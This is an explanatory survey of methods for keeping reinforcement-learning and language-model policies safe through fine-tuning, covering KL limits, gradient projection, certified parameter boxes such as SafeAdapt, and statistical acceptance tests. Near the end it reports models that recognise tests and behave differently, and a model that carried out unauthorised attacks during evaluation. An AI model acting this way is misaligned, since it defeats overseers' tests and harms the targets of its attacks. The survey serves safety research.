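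Old prompts are often unavailable, so Luo and colleagues' method, Continual Policy Optimization (not the CPO of Achiam and colleagues), instead records which parameters moved most while the model learned each task, and penalises further movement of those parameters on later tasks. The 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell only from 69.7 to 67.3 per cent. Protecting an equal number of randomly chosen parameters gave a final accuracy of 56.2 per cent. As a safety measure, the method has a gap, because safety training would normally come before the first task, and the method protects no parameters while the model learns that task. The model kept its general abilities on other tests, but Luo and colleagues did not test whether it still refused harmful requests.

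The three studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Shenfeld and colleagues show that methods that change a model less on the new task also tend to cause less forgetting. Luo and colleagues point out that limiting this change can protect earlier behaviours only when the old and new tasks are similar enough. Safety constraints often concern situations that the new task leaves out, so developers who want to preserve a constraint should measure divergence on prompts or states that test it, and then check the behaviour itself.

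### Staying close to a prediction of a trusted policy

A KL penalty is weaker than a KL limit, because a reward can outweigh it. Chen and colleagues give a formula for the best policy under such a penalty. It multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the penalty, then rescales the results to add up to 1. With their β of 0.05, a reward of 1 increases an answer's odds about 485 million times relative to answers with no reward. If an unsafe answer starts with a probability of one in a million and is the only one to receive the reward, its probability under the best policy exceeds 99 per cent. Real training may stop well before this point.

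Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that a KL limit can fail for a more fundamental reason, which is that staying close to a prediction of a trusted policy does not guarantee staying close to the policy itself. The reference for a language model is often a base model that has learned to predict what people write. The paper considers a reference that is a Bayesian predictor, which weighs several hypotheses about how the trusted policy behaves.

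Suppose a predictor is trained on many trips in which a careful driver passes the cliff, always slowly. It gives 99 per cent weight to the hypothesis that the driver always slows down there, and 1 per cent to the hypothesis that the driver speeds when carrying an urgent parcel. None of the recorded trips involved an urgent parcel, so the data cannot rule out the second hypothesis. Now suppose a robot with an urgent parcel speeds along the cliff exactly as that hypothesis predicts, although the real driver would never do so. The predictor gives the robot's behaviour at least 1 per cent of the probability that the hypothesis does, so the KL divergence for the whole trip is at most ln 100, or about 4.6. Over 1,000 steps this averages at most 0.0046 per step, less than half of a limit of 0.01.

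The length of the trip hardly affects the KL divergence, because after a few fast moves the predictor predicts more of them. On its own, the predictor would speed on only about one urgent trip in a hundred, but reward training can raise this to every trip. Cohen and colleagues make the general case with algorithmic information theory, which measures how complex something is by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Predictors built on this theory give simple hypotheses more weight, so a simple but untrustworthy way of acting can still have a low KL divergence from the predictor.

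The argument assumes that the reward differs, if only rarely, from what the designers want, since otherwise the robot would gain nothing by speeding. It also assumes that the predictor remains uncertain about some situations and that the agent is capable enough to exploit that uncertainty. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the systems they studied were too weak to show the predicted failure exactly, but they fine-tuned a language model with reinforcement learning and found evidence that the theory is "plausibly relevant in practice".

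A few recorded trips with urgent parcels would make the second hypothesis much less likely. But such data covers only situations that somebody thought to record, and a capable agent might find or create others. Developers can also test the reference policy itself, as SPoRt requires, instead of relying on its resemblance to a trusted driver. The result then holds only for the conditions tested, so a test without urgent parcels would miss the same problem.

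Cohen and colleagues also say that all leading language models are trained with a KL penalty towards a predictive base model, but Luo and colleagues report that newer training methods omit it. Cohen and colleagues' criticism of the penalty does not apply to models trained without it, but those models also lack the restraint it provides.

Cohen and colleagues propose, so far only in theory, replacing the rule "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do". Under the second rule, the robot would have to slow down beside the cliff, because the driver might not have sped there.

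## Certified regions of safe parameters

A training program can also restrict a policy's parameters directly. Unlike a penalty, this restriction holds no matter how large the reward for breaking it. The most elaborate methods compute a certified region, which is a set of parameter values that all provably produce policies within a safety limit, and keep all later updates inside it. Simpler methods freeze existing parameters, add new ones, or block changes in certain directions.

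### Freezing parameters and adding modules

A policy's behaviour on the source task cannot change if every parameter that affects it is frozen. Freezing only some of those parameters guarantees much less. The cliff robot's drift comes entirely from its general weight, so freezing its cliff weight would not prevent the drift. Freezing the general weight would prevent it, but would also prevent any learning on open ground.

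With deep networks, developers often freeze every layer except the last. Changing the last layer can still make the policy unsafe, because that layer computes the scores. Freezing the other layers can also make the new task hard to learn. In *Progressive Neural Networks*, Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016) trained networks to play the video game Pong, then moved them to variants with changes such as flipped or noisy images. Over the course of training, networks that could change only their last layer scored on average 35 per cent as much as networks that started from scratch, compared with 181 per cent for networks that could change every layer.

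After each task, a method called PackNet freezes the individual weights that matter most, leaves the rest free to change for the next task, and records which weights belong to which task. Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues (2021) tested it on a sequence of 20 simulated robot-arm tasks in *Continual World*. PackNet still learned new tasks faster than a network starting from scratch, with a forward transfer of 0.19, where 0 means no benefit from earlier tasks. Fine-tuning each time from the most helpful earlier task would give about 0.46.

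Rusu and colleagues proposed adding a new network, called a column, for each task and freezing the old columns. Each layer of the new column receives the outputs of the old columns' previous layers as extra inputs, but nothing flows back, so the old columns compute exactly what they did before. On the Pong variants, two-column networks scored 209 per cent, somewhat better than ordinary fine-tuning. The drawbacks are that the number of parameters grows with every task and that somebody has to specify which column the agent should use.

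A frozen column is no safer than a saved copy of the old policy, but it lets the new column reuse what the old one learned. In both cases, the guarantee applies only while the old policy is in control. If a robot beside the cliff uses the column trained on open ground, the careful column does not affect its speed.

### Projecting gradients

Orthogonal gradient descent leaves every parameter free to change but blocks some combinations of changes. Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues (2019), in *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning*, have the training program store the gradient of the network's output for a sample of inputs from the old task. Each stored gradient v is the direction in which that output changes fastest. The program makes the stored gradients perpendicular to one another, then removes from each new gradient g the part that lies along them:

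g̃ = g − Σ_v ( (g · v) / (v · v) ) · v

For the cliff robot, the gradient to protect is (1, 1), because the score beside the cliff is the sum of the two weights. Training on open ground pushes the weights in the direction (1, 0). Removing the part along (1, 1) leaves (0.5, −0.5), so the cliff weight falls as fast as the general weight rises. When the general weight reaches 3, the cliff weight is −5. The robot then drives at full speed 95 per cent of the time on open ground but still only 12 per cent beside the cliff. If the new task also rewarded speed beside the cliff, the projection would completely remove the resulting gradient, however large that reward was.

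The result is exact only because this policy's score is a weighted sum. In a deep network, the gradients change as the parameters do. Suppose the output is the product of two weights, both equal to 1. The protected gradient is (1, 1), so the program may raise one weight and lower the other by the same amount. A small step to 1.1 and 0.9 barely changes the output, to 0.99, but continuing to 2 and 0 reduces it to 0. Recomputing the gradients along the way would correct this, but the program no longer has the old data.

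Farajtabar and colleagues used projection to train a network on five tasks in turn, each to recognise handwritten digits with the pixels shuffled in a different way. By the end, its accuracy on the first task was 79.5 per cent, compared with 60.6 per cent for training without protection and 93.2 per cent for training on all five tasks together. Projection therefore prevented much of the forgetting but not all of it. *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) also points to the memory required, since every stored gradient contains one number per parameter. For a network of a billion parameters, two hundred gradients would need 400 gigabytes at two bytes per number.

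In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) prove that when safe behaviour depends on a few directions in parameter space, fine-tuning can start out perpendicular to these directions and still bend towards them, because the gradient turns as the parameters change. Under their conditions, the loss of safe behaviour early in training is at least proportional to the fourth power of training time, so doubling the time multiplies this minimum loss by 16.

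Springer and colleagues conclude that projection fails unless it tracks the sensitive directions as they shift. But their theorem describes training without projection. If a program removes a fixed set of directions from every update, the parameters cannot move along them. The remaining danger is that other directions become sensitive, as in the example of the two multiplied weights. How quickly projection fails in practice is unclear, because Springer and colleagues did not measure the bending in real language models, which would have required too much computation.

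### Regions in which every policy is safe

Gradient projection relies on what is true close to the old parameters. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, instead prove how far the parameters can move. They define a locally invariant domain (LID) as a connected set T of parameter values that contains the current ones and satisfies

for every θ′ in T: E[ φ(θ′, x, y) ] ≤ δ

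where φ scores a model's behaviour on an input x with correct label y, and lower is better. It could be the error rate, for example, with δ as the highest rate allowed.

Once such a set T is known, any update is safe as long as the training program moves the resulting parameters to the nearest point in T. This holds for any algorithm and any training data, including data chosen by an attacker. To protect several tasks, the program keeps the parameters inside the overlap of their sets, which can only shrink as tasks are added.

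A set containing only the current parameters satisfies the definition but allows no learning, so the aim is to find the largest possible set. Because this is intractable for arbitrary shapes, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues mostly use boxes, which give each parameter a lower and an upper limit. The nearest point in a box is easy to find because any parameter outside its limits moves back to the limit it crossed.

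A box can exclude good policies. Suppose the cliff robot counts as safe if full speed is not its most probable action beside the cliff, so its two weights must sum to less than 0. The weights start at (0, −2). The largest box centred there lets each weight move by just under 1, because raising both by 1 would bring the sum to 0. The general weight then stays below 1, which keeps the probability of full speed on open ground below 73 per cent. The weights (3, −6) would be both fast and safe, but any box containing them and the starting point also contains (3, −2), which is unsafe. The framework also allows slanted shapes, called zonotopes, which could include both good points and leave out the bad one.

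The largest box is not always the most useful. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found that their search kept enlarging the limits of parameters that hardly mattered, while the parameters needed for the next task stayed almost fixed. They therefore save boxes throughout the search and let the training program choose among them. A small sample of data from the next task also helps show which parameters need room. In one test on handwritten digits, using such a sample to freeze the 82.5 per cent of parameters that mattered least to the second task raised accuracy on that task from 20 per cent to 73 per cent. The best result without the sample was about 39 per cent.

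### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) covers the infinitely many policies in a box with a single calculation. It starts with the range of every weight and computes, layer by layer, the range of values each unit could produce for a given input. A standard activation function never falls as its input rises, so IBP applies the function to both ends of the range. The last layer gives the lowest and highest possible score for every action. If the lowest score of a safe action is above the highest score of every unsafe one, the greedy choice for that input is safe throughout the box.

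The calculation takes at most about four times as much computation as running the network once. It never certifies an unsafe box, but it can reject a safe one. Suppose a hidden unit's output h lies between 0.5 and 1.5, the safe action's score is 2h and the unsafe action's is h. IBP gives ranges of 1 to 3 and 0.5 to 1.5. These overlap, so the test fails, even though 2h is greater than h for every value in the range. This happens because IBP computes each score's range separately, without accounting for their shared dependence on h.

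Such losses build up from layer to layer, so even a narrow range in an early layer can become very wide by the output. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues warn that the early layers of deep networks can be effectively frozen. An older method, InterContiNet, also computes boxes with IBP. It starts with a large box and shrinks it until it passes. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found that it often shrank the box too far.

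Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues search for a large box using a Lagrange multiplier, which increases when the IBP bound breaks the limit. The search finishes before the new training begins, and a final IBP check confirms the box, so a badly tuned multiplier can produce a small box or none, but not an unsafe one. In the penalty methods, the multiplier acts while the policy learns, so the policy can be unsafe until the multiplier has grown enough.

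If the limit concerns an average over possible inputs, the certificate must also include a margin for sampling error. With 1,000 independent examples not used to choose the box, the margin at 95 per cent confidence is 3.9 percentage points. To certify an accuracy of 90 per cent, the worst-case accuracy in the box would have to be at least 93.9 per cent on the sample.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues obtained useful guarantees on image classification, hate-speech detection and sentiment analysis in several languages. For the two language tasks, they trained only a linear layer that reads the output of a frozen language model. IBP loses very little precision in a single layer, so these results do not show that the method would work for fine-tuning the language model itself.

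### SafeAdapt step by step

Anisimov and colleagues brought the method to reinforcement learning and called it SafeAdapt. They call the certified region a Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. Machine-learning researchers use the term for a group of different models that perform about equally well. In SafeAdapt, the set contains policies that may behave differently but are all safe on the source task.

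In reinforcement learning, a certificate for the states the old policy visited might not cover the states an updated one reaches. SafeAdapt avoids this by certifying every safety-critical state, whether or not any policy goes there. It has three phases:

1. **List the safe actions.** A program goes through every safety-critical state and records which actions have the unsafe-action label 0. For the first frozen lake the list has eight entries. The entry for cell (3,3), which has a hole to its right, is left, down and up.
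2. **Find the box.** The search looks for the largest box centred on the source policy's parameters in which, according to IBP, the greedy action is safe in every listed state.
3. **Train and clip.** PPO trains the policy on the new task. After every gradient step, the program clips each parameter back to its limits in the box.

The search in the second phase needs a measure of safety that changes smoothly with the parameters, and whether the greedy action is safe does not. SafeAdapt therefore uses the total probability of all safe actions in a state. Let M be the largest number of safe actions in any listed state. The theorem says that if the safe actions' total stays above

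M / (1 + M)

in every listed state and everywhere in the box, then every policy in the box is safe.

If a state has n safe actions whose total probability is more than n/(1+n), their average probability is more than 1/(1+n), so at least one of them has a probability above 1/(1+n). The unsafe actions share the remaining probability, which is less than 1/(1+n), so none of them can be the most probable. Since n/(1+n) grows with n, a total above M/(1+M) is enough in every state.

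On the first lake, M is 3 and the threshold is 0.75. A lower threshold would not work, because if the three safe actions had a total probability of 0.74, each could have about 0.247, and the move into the hole would be the most likely action at 0.26.

A total below the threshold does not prove that a policy is unsafe. Anisimov and colleagues correctly call low values inconclusive in their text, but part 4 of their Proposition 1 says that any total at or below n/(1+n) means the greedy action is unsafe. Suppose a policy in cell (3,3) gives left a probability of 0.40, down and up 0.15 each, and right, the move into the hole, 0.30. The safe total is 0.70, below the threshold, yet the greedy action is left, which is safe. An example in the paper's appendix contradicts part 4 in the same way. The mistake does not affect the theorem, whose proof uses only the fact that a total above the threshold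 means the greedy action is safe.

The appendix also gives a correct test for unsafe policies. With K actions in all, a safe total below 1/(1 + K − n) means that the greedy action is unsafe. For cell (3,3) this limit is 0.5, so a total between 0.5 and 0.75 doesn't show whether the greedy action is safe. Within that range, a policy can become unsafe even as its total rises. If two safe actions have probabilities of 0.45 and 0.15 and an unsafe one has 0.40, the policy is safe with a total of 0.60. Changing these to 0.38, 0.23 and 0.39 raises the total to 0.61 but makes the unsafe action the most probable. Training that only raised the total could therefore make a policy unsafe along the way, so SafeAdapt requires the total to stay above the threshold.

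### Clipping an update

For example, a policy might have one state with one safe and one unsafe action, and its two parameters might be the actions' scores (often called logits). The safe score starts at 2 and the unsafe score at 0. If the region's half-width is 0.9, clipping keeps the safe score between 1.1 and 2.9 and the unsafe score between −0.9 and 0.9.

In the worst corner of the box, the safe action scores 1.1 and the other action scores 0.9. Softmax then gives the safe action a probability of 0.55, which is above the threshold of 1/2, so the whole box is safe. With a half-width of 1, the two scores could tie.

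Suppose the new task favours the unsafe action, and a gradient step moves the scores to (0.5, 1.5). Without clipping, the policy would choose the unsafe action. Clipping raises the safe score to 1.1 and lowers the unsafe one to 0.9, so the greedy action remains safe. Even if a larger reward pushed the scores to (−100, 100), clipping would return them to the same corner.

This makes SafeAdapt a structural mechanism, as long as whoever trains the policy applies the clipping. Unlike a guard, it needs no extra component while the policy runs.

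### Results on small grids

Anisimov and colleagues compared SafeAdapt with plain PPO fine-tuning and with EWC, which only penalises changes to important parameters. The table gives averages over ten runs. The first three numeric columns show results on the source task after the update.

| Task and method | Critical-state safety rate | Trajectory safety rate | Return on source task | Return on new task |
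|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, plain fine-tuning | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, EWC | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, SafeAdapt | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Poisoned Apple, plain fine-tuning | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Poisoned Apple, EWC | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 0.86 |
| Poisoned Apple, SafeAdapt | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.96 |

SafeAdapt was the only method that stayed safe in every critical state, as the theorem requires, and its return on the new task matched that of plain fine-tuning. In Poisoned Apple, testing only trajectories would have shown no difference between the methods.

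SafeAdapt preserves safety but not skill on the source task. The Poisoned Apple policy's source-task score fell from 1.96 before the update to 0.91 after it, which is no higher than with plain fine-tuning. The comparison with EWC is limited because Anisimov and colleagues list only one penalty strength, 5,000, and a different value might have preserved more.

Frozen Lake is a fairly easy test for this method because the network's input identifies which lake the player is on. If the input that marks the second lake is 0 on the first, the weights leading from it cannot affect the policy's behaviour on the first lake, so the box can be arbitrarily wide in those directions. A developer could also save the old policy and switch back to it on the first lake. Poisoned Apple gives the network no task label, so its result is better evidence, although the player can still see where the apples are.

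Anisimov and colleagues also tried lakes of three sizes with holes arranged diagonally. The first three numeric columns give the critical-state safety rate on the source lake.

| Size | Plain fine-tuning | EWC | SafeAdapt | SafeAdapt's success rate on the new lake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 6 × 6 | 0.52 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 8 × 8 | 0.49 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.88 |

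EWC protected a larger share of critical states as the lakes grew, but its trajectory safety rate fell from 0.30 on the smallest lake to 0.12 on the largest. A longer route gives the player more chances to reach a faulty state.

The figures for the largest lake probably do not come from ten runs. Each run either succeeds or fails, so the average of ten would be a multiple of 0.1. The published average of 0.88, with a standard deviation of 0.33, fits seven successes in eight runs. If the other two runs were left out because the search found no usable box, the true success rate would be lower.

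These tasks are all tiny, with only 64 cells in the largest lake. In *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual RL via Certified Alignment*, Anisimov, Wicker and Belardinelli test a follow-up method, CertAlign (2026), on a harder problem, Lunar Lander, in which a spacecraft must fire its engines to land. They report that it was the only method they tested that preserved the source-task behaviour both provably and in practice. They describe its ability to learn the new task as "non-trivial", which is a weaker result than SafeAdapt's, since SafeAdapt matched plain fine-tuning on the small grids.

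### What the guarantee depends on

SafeAdapt's proof needs a finite list of states, which Lunar Lander doesn't have because the craft's position and speed vary continuously. Certifying only a sample of states would leave the states between them unprotected. IBP could cover a whole range of states at once, since it can handle ranges of both inputs and weights, but the bounds would be looser and the box smaller. When the input is a camera image or a page of text, it is also hard to define which range of inputs is dangerous.

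The unsafe-action labels have to be right. If an engineer overlooks the hole at (3,4), cell (3,3) drops off the list, and the certificate doesn't cover what the player does there. The proof would still be correct, but only for a lake without that hole. The same problem arises if the source task changes after certification, because the new holes aren't on the list and SafeAdapt does nothing to stop the player from falling into them.

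Labels that cover only the next step are enough if every safety-critical state has a safe action. This condition fails for a car that is too close to a wall to stop. Engineers would have to treat that state as unsafe too, and label every action that could lead to it. This requires much more knowledge of the car than recognising a collision does.

The guarantee also depends on greedy selection, where the policy always takes its most probable action. In the worst corner of the two-parameter example, a policy that samples its actions would take the unsafe one 45 per cent of the time. Developers could certify a stricter threshold, but the starting policy may not meet it. With scores of 2 and 0, the safe action starts at 88 per cent, so no box around that policy could guarantee 99 per cent. PPO also samples during training, so an agent exploring in the real world could take unsafe actions even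 with its parameters inside the box.

Before certification starts, SafeAdapt checks that the policy is safe in every listed state and stops if it is not. In the experiments, Anisimov and colleagues trained the source policies further on the listed safe actions until they were safe in all of these states. A policy that only slightly prefers a safe action can still pass, because SafeAdapt can divide the action scores by a small number, called the temperature, before applying softmax. This raises the top action's probability without changing which action is on top. Such a policy may still get a very small box, since a small change in its parameters could reverse the preference.

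The theorem does not guarantee that the box contains a good policy for the new task. If training inside the box fails, the return alone does not show whether the task requires unsafe behaviour or the box excluded a policy that was both safe and good.

One remedy is to compute a new box around the updated parameters and continue training from there. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues do this with stored data from earlier tasks, and it improved learning in their harder tests. SafeAdapt could do the same with its list of safe actions, but the cliff robot would gain only a little. Training on open ground never changes the cliff weight, so each new box would be smaller than the last. The general weight could rise to 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, but never past 2, so the robot would choose full speed on open ground less than 88 per cent of the time. To pass that limit, the robot would also have to train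 on drives beside the cliff, which would lower the cliff weight and allow a larger box.

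## Tests an updated policy must pass before use

SafeAdapt's certificate covers updates in advance, but it requires a complete list of dangerous states and a network simple enough to analyse. Developers who lack either can test the updated policy instead. In an acceptance test, the old policy stays in use until data show, at a chosen level of confidence, that the new one meets the safety limit.

The test has to check the limit that the update might have broken. All of Anisimov and colleagues' unrestricted policies would have passed a test on the second frozen lake, even though nine in ten had become unsafe on the first.

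### How many trials a test needs

Suppose a delivery robot is allowed an accident on at most 1 per cent of trips. If its true accident rate is p, the chance of no accidents in n independent trips is (1 − p)^n. For p = 0.01 and n = 300, this is 4.9 per cent, so a robot that exceeds the limit has less than a 5 per cent chance of completing 300 trips without an accident. By the rule of three, which comes from this calculation, 300 trips without an accident give 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 1 per cent. A limit of 0.1 per cent would require about 3,000 such trips.

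This test also rejects many policies that meet the limit. A robot with an accident rate of 0.5 per cent would fail it 78 per cent of the time. In a longer test of 1,000 trips, the developers can allow up to four accidents at the same level of confidence, and the same robot would pass 44 per cent of the time instead of 22.

### High-confidence policy improvement

Running hundreds of trips with an untested policy can be dangerous in itself. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, instead test the new policy on records of trips made by the old one. They use importance sampling, which multiplies the return R of each recorded trip by a weight:

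w = Π_t π_new(a_t | s_t) / π_old(a_t | s_t)

The weight w is how many times as likely the recorded actions are under the new policy as under the policy that produced them. The average of R · w, where R is the recorded return, estimates the new policy's expected return.

Suppose the old policy takes a cliff road on one trip in ten, and the new one would take it on one trip in two. Each recorded cliff trip has a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and each other trip a weight of 0.5/0.9, about 0.56. In 1,000 recorded trips, 100 used the cliff road and two of those ended in accidents. If a safe trip scores 1 and an accident 0, the weighted average is 0.99, so the new policy's estimated accident rate is 1 per cent of trips.

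If the old policy never took the cliff road, the test result depends on how developers score safety. Thomas and colleagues note that importance sampling then underestimates the average score. If safe trips score 1, the new policy's average would be 0.5, because the half of its trips with no data would count as failures, and the policy would be rejected. But if accidents score 1 and safe trips score 0, the average would be 0, and the new policy would look perfectly safe.

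The user chooses the lowest acceptable return, ρ⁻, and the acceptable probability δ of returning a policy that falls below it. The program then works in three steps:

1. **Split the data.** One-fifth of the recorded trips form a training set, and the rest form a test set.
2. **Choose one candidate.** Using the training set, the program looks for the policy with the highest predicted return among those it expects to pass the test.
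3. **Test the candidate.** Using the test set, the program calculates a lower bound on the candidate's return at confidence 1 − δ. If the bound is at least ρ⁻, the program returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "no solution found".

The program needs separate test data because a policy chosen for its results on one set of trips will tend to look better on those trips than it really is. It tests only one candidate because each extra candidate is another chance for a bad policy to pass by luck. With two candidates, the probability of error could be as high as 2δ.

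Thomas and colleagues tried three ways to calculate the lower bound. A concentration inequality makes no assumption about the shape of the data's distribution, but it gives a very conservative bound. A t-test and the bootstrap need less data, but they rely on approximations, so their error rates can exceed δ. On *Mountain Car*, a standard task in which a weak car must climb out of a valley, the concentration inequality needed 900 recorded runs to find a safe improvement. This fell to 400 when the program limited how far the candidate could move from the old policy. The bootstrap needed as few as 50. The allowed error rate was 5 per cent, but every version wrongly approved a policy less than 0.6 per cent of the time on Mountain Car, and never on a small grid task or an advertising task.

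Long episodes make this kind of test much harder because the weight, like SPoRt's bound, is a product of one ratio per step. A few trips can then dominate the estimate, and the program needs far more data to get a useful bound.

### Seldonian algorithms

The 2015 method tests only the return, so a policy that earns more by breaking a safety limit can pass. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), let the user define a separate measure of harm, g, where any value above zero is unacceptable. An algorithm is Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, if it satisfies

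Pr( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ

D is the data and a(D) is the policy the algorithm returns. As before, the algorithm chooses a candidate on one part of the data and tests it on another, but the test now concerns g. To test for safety drift, a developer could set g to the policy's expected cost on the source task minus the limit d.

Thomas and colleagues tried this on a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The policy calculated how much insulin to inject before a meal, and g measured how much more low blood sugar it caused than the initial policy did. An ordinary algorithm often returned policies that increased low blood sugar, even though its reward penalised it. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it could find a better policy with one to five months of data. By the rule of three, its failure rate in this simulator was probably below 1.5 per cent. Much of the difference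 may come from the Seldonian algorithm's ability to return "no solution found", since the ordinary algorithm always returned the policy with the best prediction, however little data it had.

The formula limits how often the algorithm makes a mistake, but the share of approved policies that are unsafe can be much higher. Suppose 90 of 100 candidates are unsafe and each has a 5 per cent chance of passing, while each of the 10 safe ones has a 50 per cent chance. On average, 4.5 unsafe and 5 safe candidates pass, so nearly half of the approved policies are unsafe. A policy that passes is therefore more likely to be safe when the training method already produces mostly safe policies.

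### Keeping the old policy where data are thin

Rejecting a whole policy can be wasteful if the data are thin in only a few states. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes proposed a more selective method, SPIBB, in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017). SPIBB counts how often each action appears in the data for each state. If the count is below a threshold, the new policy must give that action the same probability as the old one. SPIBB can optimise the remaining probabilities freely.

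For example, a robot might drive slowly with a probability of 0.7, at medium speed with 0.2 and at full speed with 0.1. If the data contain hundreds of records of the first two actions but only three of full speed, the probability of full speed stays at 0.1. The program can divide the other 0.9 between slow and medium in any proportion.

This rule counters the drift that affects the cliff robot. Training on open ground produces no records from beside the cliff, so the robot has to behave there exactly as before, even if its shared weights change. But SPIBB also keeps the old policy's faults. The robot would still drive at full speed beside the cliff 12 per cent of the time, because there is no data to justify a lower figure.

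*Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) replaces the threshold with a gradual rule that allows larger changes where the estimates are more certain. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) covers cases where the program must estimate the old policy from its recorded actions. These methods guarantee, with high probability, a return at least about as good as the old policy's, but they do not guarantee that the new policy will stay within a separate safety limit. *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (2021), by Satija, Thomas, Pineau and Laroche, adds such limits for problems with a finite number of states.

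### Testing one update after another

A test that rarely passes an unsafe update can still pass one over many updates. If 20 updates are all unsafe and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. The same calculation applies if a developer retrains a rejected policy up to 20 times to get a version that passes.

The 2015 paper wrongly gave the maximum probability of error over k updates as 2δ. Thomas corrected this to kδ in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (2017). He added that nobody had yet proved the tighter bound of 1 − (1 − δ)^k for this method, because the tests share training data and so are not independent. For 20 updates at δ = 0.05, the proven bound is 100 per cent, so it provides no guarantee.

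Stricter tests solve this problem with a moderate amount of extra testing. Setting δ to 0.25 per cent for each of 20 tests keeps the total risk below 5 per cent. Each test then needs about 600 clean trips, instead of 300, to show that the accident rate is below 1 per cent. If the developers don't know how many updates there will be, they can start with δ = 2.5 per cent and halve it for each new test. The total risk then never exceeds 5 per cent, and each test needs only about 69 more clean trips than the last.

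Thomas and colleagues recommended keeping old test data so that the test set would grow, but reusing data breaks the exact guarantee because the results of earlier tests affect which policies the program tries next. Later candidates may therefore suit the old data unusually well. The researchers expected this effect to be small, and their low error rates support this. The risk is greater for a fixed set of prompts that developers reuse through hundreds of rounds of training.

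*Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) uses repeated tests to improve a driving policy. A candidate replaces the current policy only if the lower bound on its performance exceeds the current policy's estimated performance. Whichever policy is kept becomes the standard for the next test. If a bad candidate passes by luck, later candidates face a lower standard, so a safety limit should stay fixed even when the performance target changes.

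### What a passed test can miss

**Rare states.** Suppose a robot always crashes in a situation that occurs on one trip in 10,000. A test of 300 trips has a 3 per cent chance of including that situation. The robot meets a crash-rate limit of 1 per cent, but a fleet that makes a million trips would still crash about 100 times. If the limit requires safe behaviour in every state, testers have to create the rare situations deliberately.

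**Changed conditions.** The guarantee assumes that the test data represent the conditions in which the policy will work. A robot might have accidents on 20 per cent of icy trips and on no others. If 1 per cent of trips are icy during the test, its accident rate is 0.2 per cent, and it has a 55 per cent chance of completing 300 trips without an accident. In a winter when half the trips are icy, the rate would be 10 per cent. Thomas and colleagues (2015) warn that the guarantees are only approximate if the environment changes, and mention that companies often retrain advertising policies daily for this reason.

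**Models that recognise a test.** A language model may behave differently when it detects signs of a test, and running more of the same trials does not correct for this. A model that breaks a limit in 5 per cent of real conversations but never in a recognisable test can pass a million such trials. Recognising a test does not always improve behaviour. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) describes tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by the UK's AI Security Institute. The model often seemed to know it was in a simulation but still carried out unauthorised attacks, including on targets it had described as real.

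One response is to make tests resemble actual use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulated deployment that draws on internal traffic from Codex, the company's coding tool. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests with monitoring and adversarial audits, and explains the limits of each.

### Policies that learn while in use

An acceptance test normally compares two fixed policies. In a January 2026 essay, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that a single evaluation before release loses its value if the model keeps learning afterwards. In its example, an imaginary programming assistant refuses to write malware during evaluation. After release, some users object to refusals, most of them for legitimate reasons. If the assistant learns from user satisfaction, it gradually refuses less often, and within months the evaluation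 may no longer describe its behaviour accurately. According to the essay, frontier models did not yet learn in this way.

Testing more often does not fully solve the problem, because the assistant could learn from the tests and get better at passing them. Developers could avoid this by training one copy while a fixed copy serves users. They would test a snapshot of the learning copy, keep the test conversations out of its training data, and release the snapshot only if it passed.

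The number of trials needed depends on how often developers release updates. If the limit on the failure rate is 1 per cent, and the total risk of a wrong approval over a year must stay below 5 per cent, hourly releases would require about 1,200 trials without a failure per test, or more than 10 million a year. Daily releases would require about 890 per test, or roughly 320,000 a year. Automated tests of a language model might reach these numbers, but real trips by a robot probably could not.

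The Initiative also suggests drift bounds, which would require a new evaluation whenever a model moves too far from the version evaluators tested. The bounds could reduce the number of tests, but a small distance, like a small KL divergence, does not prove that the model is still safe. Checking the internal mechanisms behind refusals might give earlier warning, but the Initiative acknowledges that the tools for tracking these mechanisms through training do not yet exist.

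### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI cancelled a major release in September 2026 because of test results. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that the company had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

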